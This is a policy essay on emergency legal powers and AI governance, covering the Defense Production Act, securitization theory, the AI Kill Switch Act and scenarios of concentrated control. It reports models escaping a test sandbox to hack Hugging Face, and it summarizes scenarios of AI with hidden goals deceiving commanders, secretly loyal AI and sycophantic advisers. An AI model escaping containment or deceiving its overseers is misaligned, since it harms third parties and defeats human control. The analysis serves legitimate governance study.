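Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, subject to short deadlines, that can do almost anything an act of Parliament could do, including taking property without compensation. Ministers can act when an event is about to cause serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to communications, energy or the supply of money. An AI system attacking the power grid would clearly qualify, but a laboratory merely building a very capable model might not.

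The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days. Even with approval, they expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations cannot change the Human Rights Act. British ministers did not use this law even for COVID-19, relying instead on public health law and a new statute. Like the DPA's allocation power, it is untested on AI.

### The first week of an AI emergency

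Suppose a US president declared an AI emergency tomorrow, with the DPA still in force.

| Action | Main legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Put government orders for chips, cloud computing or AI models first | DPA priority orders | Very little, since agencies already do this |
| Demand test results and details of training | DPA, Title VII | A lawsuit over how much the government may ask |
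| Cut off foreign customers | Export controls, IEEPA | The exemption for information, and models already published |
| Remove a company's models from military systems | Supply chain laws | The conflicting rulings of 2026 |
| Make a company drop its contractual limits | DPA allocation | No court has ruled on it |
| Stop a training run or disconnect a data center | DPA allocation, the Communications Act | A weak legal basis |

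The president could take the first three steps within days and would probably win most of the lawsuits. All three steps give the government information, access or control over foreigners. The steps that would restrain an American company at home have much less legal support.

A lasting license requirement for training powerful models would need a new law, and forced retraining or a government takeover of an AI company very probably would too. The DPA originally let presidents requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The 1948 draft law still permits the government to seize a plant whose operator refuses certain military orders. But Congress had factories and mines in mind, and a seized laboratory would be of limited use if its researchers resigned.

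Even with weak legal authority, a president might be able to halt AI training for a week. If a president used the DPA to order every laboratory to stop training, most would probably comply while their lawyers prepared a challenge, because their executives would not want to risk prison to avoid a few days' delay. A judge could suspend the order within days, as judges sometimes do. But the Washington court let the Pentagon's label stand for more than six months before ruling on it, citing an active conflict as a reason for caution.

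## Would governments treat transformative AI as an emergency?

A president with the power to halt AI training for a week may never want to use it. Its use depends largely on whether the president and the people who would carry out the orders come to see AI as an emergency. By late 2026 the evidence on this was mixed.

### Calling something an emergency and declaring one

In the United States, the powers tied to a national emergency become available only when the president formally declares one under the National Emergencies Act (NEA).

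Parliaments have readily called climate change an emergency. Britain's House of Commons approved a motion declaring a climate emergency in May 2019. Canada's House of Commons did the same in June, by 186 votes to 63, and the European Parliament followed in November, by 429 to 225. None of these votes gave a government new powers. The day after the Canadian vote, Justin Trudeau's cabinet approved expanding an oil pipeline. Britain adopted a stricter emissions target that summer, but it used the ordinary legislative process to amend an existing climate law.

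American campaigners wanted Joe Biden to formally declare a climate emergency, which would have let him restrict crude oil exports, among other things. In August 2023 he told an interviewer that "practically speaking" he had already declared one, but he had made no formal declaration and the exports continued.

In August 2023, President Biden declared a national emergency over China's progress in AI and other technologies. So in a narrow legal sense, AI has been part of an American national emergency since then, though few people outside the investment business noticed.

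A government can also take unusual measures without declaring an emergency or using the word. In June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked an export law that temporarily kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. OpenAI then delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). Counting emergency declarations will therefore miss some of the most important cases.

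### Securitization

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of how an issue comes to get this kind of treatment in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They called the process securitization. Somebody presents an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics come to seem justified. To apply the theory to a case, one asks four questions:

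- Who is speaking, and do they have the standing to be believed?
- What do they say is in danger? It might be a state, an economy, a way of life or the human species.
- Which audience has to accept the claim?
- What measures follow that people would otherwise have rejected?

A speech declaring an emergency is only an attempt to have an issue treated as one. It succeeds when the audience accepts the claim and tolerates the breaking of ordinary rules. The climate declarations mostly did not get that far. The speakers had authority and described a grave danger, but they proposed motions for targets and plans, which governments can produce through normal politics.

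The theory, by design, applies whether or not the danger is real. A government can securitize something that never happened, such as the second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, or ignore something that is about to kill many people. The theory is therefore useful for describing what governments do, but not for deciding whether they should do it.

Later theorists, including Thierry Balzacq, complained that the book was vague about the audience. The vagueness matters in the United States, where a president can declare an emergency without persuading anyone first. Officials, companies and judges become the audience afterwards, when they decide how far to cooperate.

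### The July 2026 incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment where it was measuring their hacking skills with internet access restricted. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for help with the test. According to Fatimah, the models included the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face had reported the break-in a week earlier without knowing who was behind it.

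The White House reacted calmly. An official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Some members of Congress were more alarmed. Within two days, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a company to shut down a dangerous model. Six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) wrote that "these are no ordinary cybersecurity incidents" and raised the possible consequences for national security.

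Then the pace slowed. The Next Web (2026) reported that by early September OpenAI had answered some of Congress's 23 questions but had withheld the logs, and that the kill switch bill was still in committee. The same article notes that the European Union did not need to ask for such a report because its AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

So the incident led to an attempt at securitization that persuaded part of its audience. The machine was out of its makers' control and the victim had no part in the test, which are features that usually alarm people. But the damage fell mainly on one startup, and few voters could have felt it.

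### Trump's kill switch and Sanders's emergency

Three months before the incident, a Fox Business interviewer asked Trump whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, and he replied that "there should be." The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building AI far beyond human ability, welcomed the remark in *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Trump did not follow his answer with a bill or an order creating such a switch.

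By September, however, he was calling the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" as industry leaders issued a new round of warnings, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He thought existing law already gave him enough power over the companies, so he had little reason to ask Congress for more, but he did not rule out using that power.

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that he has no power to do so and that the speech changed no law. Sanders said AI could eliminate many millions of jobs. His prepared remarks also cited warnings by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio about human extinction, according to Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI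 a national emergency*.

Sanders said the emergency "demands immediate and bold action from Congress," and did not ask Trump to use emergency powers. His bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, written with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Announcing it in September made him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Enforcing the ban could still give the executive delegated power, but only after a majority in both chambers had agreed to the terms.

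The bill has not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Even if they united behind it, which is far from certain, Trump could veto it.

Some of the loudest warnings come from the AI companies themselves, which is unusual because they would bear the burden of any restrictions. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic wrote in a leaked prospectus for investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Executives are easier to believe because they know a great deal about the danger, but their having products to sell gives skeptics a reason to dismiss them.

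### Public ownership and the Manhattan Project

If AI became an emergency, a government might want to own it. The British investor Ian Hogarth came close to proposing this in a *Financial Times* essay in April 2023. He described an arrangement in which researchers would build the most advanced systems only inside a highly secure facility, and the law would forbid anyone else to try. Within months the British government had put him in charge of its new AI task force, which tests companies' models and does not build rivals to them.

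American proposals for public ownership have been milder. In June 2026 Sanders suggested giving the government a stake in AI companies and paying Americans $1,000 a year from it. The Trump administration had already taken about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, mostly by turning promised grants into shares. A stake of that size gives the government money and some influence but does not put officials in charge of research.

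Officials have often invoked the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on it to develop AI as capable as people at most tasks. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses government supercomputers and data to speed up science with AI. His order compared the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's and described a "race for global technology dominance." In September 2026 Senator Thom Tillis said the industry needed "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself.

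These three proposals have almost nothing in common. The original project was a government monopoly under an army general, and most of Congress did not know what it was paying for. Tillis described nearly the opposite. The comparison shows that a speaker thinks AI is important, but very little about who they think should control it.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build human-level AI and then superintelligence. He argued that AI would soon be able to do the work of AI researchers, which would accelerate progress, and that the resulting systems would determine which country was militarily dominant. He thought no startup could protect such a secret from Chinese spies, and that the government would not leave such a weapon in a startup's hands. He expected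 officials to notice late and then act very quickly, as they had with COVID-19, when Congress went from near inaction to spending about a tenth of a year's national income within weeks. He thought the companies would agree to join the project, much as defense contractors work for the Pentagon, rather than being crudely seized.

Parts of this forecast have held up well. He predicted that the mood in Washington would darken around 2026 or 2027, and in Congress it has. Security agencies have become much more involved, and the government has delayed the release of models from two leading companies. But nobody has merged the laboratories or moved their researchers to a secure site. The companies are competing for customers and investors, and the president has told them to look after safety themselves. At the end of 2026 the government was screening private products but not running the laboratories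 that make them. The period he named has not ended, so his forecast could still come true.

### Why AI might stay in ordinary politics

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up the screening. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) calls the order a fundamental change from Trump's earlier hands-off approach and notes that Trump had recently backed away from a previous draft. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be screened. Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other partners.

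All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The order also deals with models that are nearly ready for release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that companies' promises to show officials their products before release would not have stopped them.

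The June order can also support the opposite reading, because it put an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models matter, and the tests are secret. A later president could make this procedure compulsory far more quickly than create a new one.

On September 29, after weeks of disclosures about AI systems misbehaving, Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies for lunch at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with him that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding," and Basu describes it as formalizing self-regulation. When reporters asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people." According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as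 AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely," though it allows that laws may make sense later.

It is hard for a government to present AI as a security threat while its leader is celebrating it. Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), whereas Sanders wants to ban superintelligence.

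Fear of China also works against restrictions. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September because "we will lose our edge to China." When Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a bill creating an AI safety board, Ted Cruz objected, partly for the same reason. He also said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that Congress should not legislate hastily.

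But fear of losing the AI race is also a claim about survival. Two presidents have warned that losing would endanger American power, and much of Congress agrees. The 2023 emergency restricted investment in China, and the 2025 energy emergency is helping to power data centers. So far, American governments have treated falling behind in AI as an emergency much more readily than AI itself. Emergency measures to stay ahead help AI companies grow, whereas measures aimed at the dangers of AI would restrain them.

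Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason to expect no emergency. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. It distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it, and both from adoption, which is slow. Factories had electric motors for roughly forty years before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals, banks and armies have good reasons to adopt AI cautiously. If the effects arrive this slowly, legislatures will have time to respond, and drastic controls would mainly concentrate power in a few hands.

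This view is mostly about how fast people put AI to use, so rapid gains in what AI can do don't refute it. The July incident is a more serious problem for it. Those models did harm before anyone outside OpenAI had adopted the most capable of them, so slow adoption gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was a familiar kind of security failure, which better defenses can handle. The disagreement depends on whether a laboratory accident could be large enough to matter to a whole country. If it could, a country might face a sudden emergency even if its economy changes gradually.

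### Three possible triggers

Past American responses to emergencies have varied considerably depending on the trigger. The cases below were chosen to illustrate three possible triggers for an AI emergency: a sudden disaster, a rival's breakthrough and slow economic disruption. They can't be used to estimate how often each response occurs.

| Event | Main response | Delay | Emergency declared? |
|---|---|---|---|
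| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Authorization of military force | 3 days | Yes |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | Six-month pause in deep-water drilling | 5 weeks | No national emergency |
| Colonial Pipeline hack, 2021 | Looser limits on fuel truckers' hours | 2 days | A regional one |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Decision to pursue a hydrogen bomb | 4 months from Truman's announcement of the test | Not until the Korean War |
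| Sputnik, 1957 | Creation of NASA | 10 months | No |
| Factory jobs lost to Chinese imports, from about 2000 | Tariffs on China, then on most countries | About 18 years | Yes, in 2025 |
| Opioid deaths, from the late 1990s | A public health declaration | Almost 20 years | A public health emergency, in 2017 |

A sudden disaster gets the quickest response, but the response depends on whom people blame. Congress tends to give the president broad military power after an enemy attack, while officials usually act against the industry after an industrial accident. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers and caused an enormous oil spill, Barack Obama's administration used existing law to pause deep-water drilling. A judge blocked the pause in June 2010. The Interior Department issued a new version in July and lifted it in October.

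An AI accident that killed people might prompt a similar response. Officials could pause drilling because a statute already let them suspend work on offshore leases, but no comparable statute covers AI training. A president would have to stretch emergency law or the Defense Production Act (DPA), or wait for Congress. Senator Brian Schatz, who supports Warner's bill, said in September that the Senate should return to Washington if a "catastrophic event" happened during its recess. By refusing to pass ordinary rules beforehand, Congress makes it more likely that the first real restrictions on AI will be emergency measures.

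A rival's breakthrough has usually led governments to speed up. After the Soviet atomic test, Truman asked three officials to advise him on building a hydrogen bomb, which most of the scientists on the government's main advisory committee had opposed. He met the three on January 31, 1950, and approved the work after about seven minutes. He had not declared an emergency, and Congress had not debated the question in public. A rival's breakthrough can leave control with far fewer people and create almost no legal record.

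The closest AI example so far was much milder. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival American ones at a much lower cost, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. In April his administration restricted sales of another Nvidia chip to China, then decided that summer to allow them again. A Chinese system with an obvious military advantage would presumably cause more alarm.

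Slow economic disruption is the least likely of the three to bring prompt emergency action, because it doesn't begin on a particular day. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports led to the loss of at least 2 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. No president declared an emergency over it in those years. The government did not declare an opioid emergency until 2017, and the fund attached to that declaration held about $57,000.

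Two things could change this. A slow crisis can set off a sudden one, as the Depression did when the banks failed in 1933, and mass layoffs could likewise end in a financial panic or serious unrest. A president can also declare an old problem an emergency because the powers are useful, as Trump did with trade deficits in 2025. A future president could do the same with job losses from AI.

### What would count as evidence?

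Speeches, including Sanders's, are weak evidence that governments would treat AI as an emergency, because politicians can call it one without consequence. An emergency declaration would be better evidence if it named AI systems themselves as the threat. Another declaration aimed at China or the electricity supply would only continue the present pattern.

The clearest sign that a government was treating AI as an emergency would be a safety measure it imposed over the companies' open resistance. Examples include an order to stop a training run, compulsory review instead of voluntary review, or officials inside a laboratory with authority over its research. Any of these would count even if the government relied on an ordinary statute. It would also be significant if Trump or Republican leaders in Congress began to describe AI as a danger to survival, since they have so far refused to.

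The best evidence that governments would not treat AI as an emergency would be an accident worse than the one in July that again led only to letters, hearings and promises. It would also be evidence if the new Congress took AI very seriously but regulated it like aircraft and medicines, with a law that set safety standards, had an agency enforce them and let companies appeal to the courts. A single quiet year would prove little, because governments did very little about COVID-19 until a few weeks before they closed the schools.

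## Would an AI emergency narrow control more than past ones?

Past emergencies have already put formal control in the hands of one person, and it cannot be narrowed further. Lincoln ran the Union's war for eleven weeks without Congress, and an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. An AI emergency could still concentrate power further if it lasted longer, or if the leader needed fewer people to carry out orders and gave fewer people a chance to object. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI makes all of this more likely.

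### Rozenshtein's argument

Rozenshtein observes that American courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, so in his view the main limit on emergency power has been that emergencies end. AI could remove this limit because hostile states can use it to find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them far more often. If the threat never falls, a president will always have a reason to keep emergency powers.

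In one hypothetical scenario, a foreign state uses AI to attack American power grids, banks or water plants. Within hours, the president invokes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Defense Production Act and inherent executive power. Government AI systems begin to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack is over in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues, and the next emergency adds to it.

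The same lecture mentions that more than 40 national emergencies are in force, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that emergencies used to end. Many past crises ended while the emergency powers, including surveillance, continued. AI would mainly change how much a government could do with surveillance. After 2001 the National Security Agency could collect Americans' phone records in bulk, but it could never have hired enough analysts to study them all.

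Rozenshtein also argues that AI could let one president steer the whole executive branch, which has nearly three million employees. Presidents have always struggled to do this. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein describes a model he calls "TrumpGPT," trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to check their memos against it. It could give a presidential opinion on subjects no president has time to think about, such as organic food labels or rural broadband. The president would occasionally review a sample of its answers and correct them.

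Many conservative lawyers believe in a "unitary executive," the theory that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president personally. Rozenshtein argues that AI could make this theory work in practice. His main real example is from early 2025, when DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, set up an AI model to sort federal workers' replies to mass emails. He later said he did not know how far that effort got.

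### Replies from Goldsmith and DiNapoli

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation from December 2025, Goldsmith and Rozenshtein used a recent case to discuss whether an AI model could predict what a president would want. In September 2025 the US military struck a suspected drug boat and then hit it a second time. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, doubted that a model trained on Trump's statements would have predicted this any better than the officials and officers involved.

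Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable, but replied that the AI would only have to do better than the existing chain of human subordinates. He said it would matter most in routine decisions that nobody close to the president sees. For example, a model could score every asylum application, and a president could set it to reject or accept nearly all of them.

Goldsmith also pointed out that presidents learn things when agencies argue with each other. He suggested that a sensible president might prefer a model trained on the judgment of an expert defense secretary, who might rely on someone lower down, so many people would still be involved. He doubted that the government was competent to build such a system within three to five years. He also asked why it would amount to dictatorship if voters had elected the president and the AI obeyed the law. Rozenshtein answered that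 nobody is sure how to make an AI obey the law, and that people who trust one president with this power should also think about the next president.

During the conversation, Rozenshtein retreated to a smaller claim, that even a president who was 10% more powerful would be a very big change. He readily compared AI to the telegraph, which let Lincoln send orders directly to his generals, though they sometimes ignored those orders. This smaller claim is much easier to believe, but it gives much less reason to expect an AI emergency to be unlike any before it.

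In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, thinks a president would gain more power from information flowing up to a single model in the Oval Office than from copies of the president's opinions flowing down. Separate AI agents might cover defense, diplomacy and finance, and the president would question them all through one system. Most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not bind the president. Privacy rights and record-keeping laws would still bind the president, and the Constitution may require a president to make some decisions personally.

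An AI emergency would reduce the number of advisers more than the number of people who must agree to a decision. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy first leaned toward an air strike, then chose a naval blockade after days of argument among about a dozen advisers, none of whom had a veto. A president might be tempted to replace such a group with a faster AI model, but DiNapoli warns that these models tend to flatter their users, a fault known as sycophancy.

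### An emergency without a surrender

Germany and Japan surrendered in 1945, which gave Americans an obvious moment to ask for an end to wartime controls. The threat from hackers using AI models has no comparable end, because no one can surrender for all of them and a company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. Competition with China has no agreed endpoint either, and Rozenshtein thinks it could itself become a permanent emergency.

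But emergencies without a clear end are well documented, even without AI. The 2001 US authorization to use force against terrorists is still in effect, although most COVID-19 restrictions ended without anything like a treaty to mark the pandemic's end.

The claim that an AI threat would stay high is a forecast that depends on attackers keeping their advantage over defenders. That advantage may not last, because a program has a limited number of flaws, and a defender with good enough AI might find and fix most of them before anyone could exploit them. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, cites theoretical work as predicting that better AI will eventually favor defenders in cyberspace. A dangerous period of several years could still be long enough for a temporary power to become routine.

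### When the executive's own AI judges the threat

Congress relied on the Johnson administration's account of the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, but people in the chain of command had doubts. The officer commanding the two destroyers cabled within hours that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful. If an AI system detects and assesses an attack, fewer people may know enough to object. Rozenshtein borrows the phrase "double black box" from the law professor Ashley Deeks to describe how secrecy hides the system from Congress and the courts, while the system's complexity hides its reasoning even from the officials who run it.

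Governments have relied on machines for warnings of attack for decades, and the machines have made mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. If the system had reported straight to the country's leader, with its own recommendation attached, no officer would have been able to judge the warning first.

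No president is known to have declared an emergency because an AI model recommended it, so this danger is still mostly a forecast. The danger would be greater if the president could also choose or adjust the model, since a leader who wanted an emergency could keep asking until a model recommended one. Human advisers also tell leaders what they want to hear, but they can resign and explain why.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, an AI system with its own hidden goals convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both militaries then hand over more control to AI. In that ending, the president loses power along with everyone else.

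### Decisions that finish before anyone can review them

Another of Rozenshtein's scenarios begins at 3:47 a.m., when a foreign military's AI probes the computers that run the East Coast's electrical grid. An American military AI notices within 30 milliseconds. In less than a second, it chooses to counterattack, using authority that officials gave it in advance. Three minutes later, it has shut down foreign air defenses and damaged foreign power grids. An officer hears about this at 3:51, the president at 7:30, and congressional leaders when CNN reports it.

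In this scenario, whoever wrote the rules for the counterattack, perhaps months earlier, made the real decision, and the president made none. A legislature would have had plenty of time to debate those rules, much as Elaine Scarry recommends for other emergencies. So if only a few officials took part, the reason would be secrecy or habit.

Machines already act at this speed in narrow defensive jobs. Since 1980, American warships have carried guns that can automatically track and shoot at incoming missiles. The hypothetical automatic attack on another country's power grid would be a much bigger step.

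The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that once AI can do the work of human researchers, the world could see a century of technological progress in a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the last century at ten times its real speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real discussions, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

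Courts would also struggle to keep up. The lawsuit over Trump's emergency tariffs took ten and a half months to reach a final ruling. If technology moved ten times faster, it would change as much in that time as it now does in almost nine years. Most political decisions would not have to speed up just because research did, but a government afraid of falling behind might act as if they had to.

Courts are most useful when they can stop an unlawful act before it happens. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that AI could let the executive finish such an act before a judge has time to intervene. The victims would then have to sue for compensation, which is hard to win from the federal government.

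### Replacing officials and soldiers

Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt at martial law failed partly because soldiers and police delayed or disobeyed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that all governments, including dictatorships, depend on people in this way. Workers pay taxes, officials use judgment when they apply the law, and soldiers can refuse to fire. A government that mistreats its security forces, or the people they come from, risks being overthrown.

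AI could weaken each of these ties. If machines produced most of a country's wealth, the government could tax the machines' owners and would have less reason to care whether ordinary people were educated or content. This already happens to some extent in countries that live on oil money, where rulers who don't need taxpayers tend to listen to them less. AI systems could also take over office work and policing. Nobody would have to plan any of this, because each step could look like a way to save money or keep up with a rival country.

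*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, is about people who seize power deliberately. Someone planning a coup today has to persuade soldiers to join, but robots and drones that obeyed one person would remove that need. The army would not have to be fully automated, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units did not intervene.

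In one of Forethought's examples, the military rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival country rises. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first. An emergency makes this kind of mistake more likely because it creates pressure to deploy quickly and gives the head of state special powers to do so. Forethought says all this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It also depends on large numbers of capable robots, and armies still rely on human soldiers.

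A milder version needs much less technology. O'Keefe and his coauthors note that officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, partly because a later government might prosecute them, and that insiders exposed the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. An AI system built to obey and keep secrets would neither refuse illegal orders nor expose abuse, although developers could try to build one that refused unlawful orders. O'Keefe and his coauthors concede in the same article that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

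Some evidence suggests that AI would narrow control further. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze video, in which 20 people now do work that used to take 2,000. The 20 can still object, but far fewer people are in a position to notice that something is wrong. Suppose each person involved in an illegal operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person exposes it is about 86% with 2,000 people and about 2% with 20.

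### Could a government takeover widen control?

Private companies, rather than governments, build and run the strongest AI systems, and a few unelected executives decide what those systems are for. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that such a dangerous technology cannot be left in the hands of "oligarchs." Even Trump has spoken warmly of partial public ownership, calling a partnership "a beautiful thing" in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

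A lawsuit revealed an old email in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned Elon Musk and Sam Altman against a structure that would let someone become a dictator by controlling AI. Forethought thinks company leaders are the people most likely to build AI with secret loyalties. If most of a chief executive's staff were obedient AI systems, he could order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him without any human employee needing to know. Government inspectors with real access might catch this.

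Leaving power in private hands can also weaken the government's ability to protect people. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that freedom depends on a balance between a state strong enough to enforce the law and a society strong enough to restrain the state. AI could upset that balance by giving the state overwhelming surveillance powers, or by giving private groups so much power that the state can no longer govern them. An emergency takeover might be a reasonable response to private groups that have become too powerful, but it would increase the risk of overwhelming state surveillance.

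Public accountability is probably the best argument for a government takeover. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can impeach one, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. That accountability only helps if the public knows what the government is doing with the AI, and an emergency project would probably be secret.

Others think control is already less narrow than it looks. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead, whereas the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had one company far ahead. Rivals have similar models, and customers and researchers can go elsewhere if one executive misuses a model. Chinese companies and the Chinese government compete as well. Companies can also refuse a government's demands or sue, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

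These checks are a reason to worry less about company control, but also to oppose a government takeover that would remove them. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes government control and notes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for it. Forethought, which fears company leaders more than Thierer does, still advises governments not to merge AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other dangers.

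### Who would have to agree?

Whether a takeover widens control depends on the decision. Suppose a company has an unreleased AI model that can do the work of the company's researchers. Someone has to decide whether to let it build a more powerful successor. Someone also has to decide whether to use it to disable a rival country's military networks.

Two sources, the scenario *AI 2027* and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), describe in some detail who might make these decisions if the government stepped in. The second proposes ways to make a single AI project run by the US government safer, but takes no position on whether the government should run one.

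| Who runs the system | Agreement needed to build the successor | Agreement needed to attack the networks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | The chief executive | The president and the chief executive | Roughly how things work now |
| A company under a DPA order | The chief executive | The president | Untested law |
| A joint project | 6 of 10 committee members | The president, after consulting the committee | Scenario: *AI 2027* |
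| A government project | 4 of 5 board members | The president | Proposal: Hastings-Woodhouse |

The first row is a simplification, because a company's board can overrule or dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI also has a four-member safety committee that can halt the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that the committee would keep its existing powers when the company restructured. But an unreleased model can build its successor, so the committee's power to halt releases might not apply.

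Employees can affect who controls a company more than its formal rules do. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A company whose AI could do its researchers' work would be much less vulnerable to such a threat.

If the courts uphold the DPA order, it removes the company's veto over military use, so the number of people who must agree falls from two to one. This is the least speculative way an emergency could narrow control of AI, because the model, the statute and the disagreement already exist. The order doesn't give the president a say in the decision about the successor, because the DPA provides only a weak basis for stopping that work.

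In *AI 2027*, the government steps in after a newspaper reports that the leading company's AI may be working against its makers. The White House considers replacing the company's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. Instead, it adds several officials to a joint committee with the company's leaders. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect AI, which leads to disaster. In the other, two members switch their votes, the committee chooses to slow down, and humanity survives.

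In the second ending, the president then uses the DPA to shut down the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to the leading company. This raises the leading company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The plan works only because the heads of the five companies agree not to sue in return for a place in the project. The enlarged committee has ten to twenty members, about half of them government officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the rules the AI follows, and members can read each other's conversations with it, so that nobody can use it to plot against the rest.

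The committee has more members than Churchill's War Cabinet had. But it has replaced six companies that could each have made their own decisions, so the country has fewer independent decision makers. During the 2028 presidential campaign, the committee has to decide which candidates may get advice from its AI. It chooses to treat both major parties equally, partly because its members fear being exposed if they don't.

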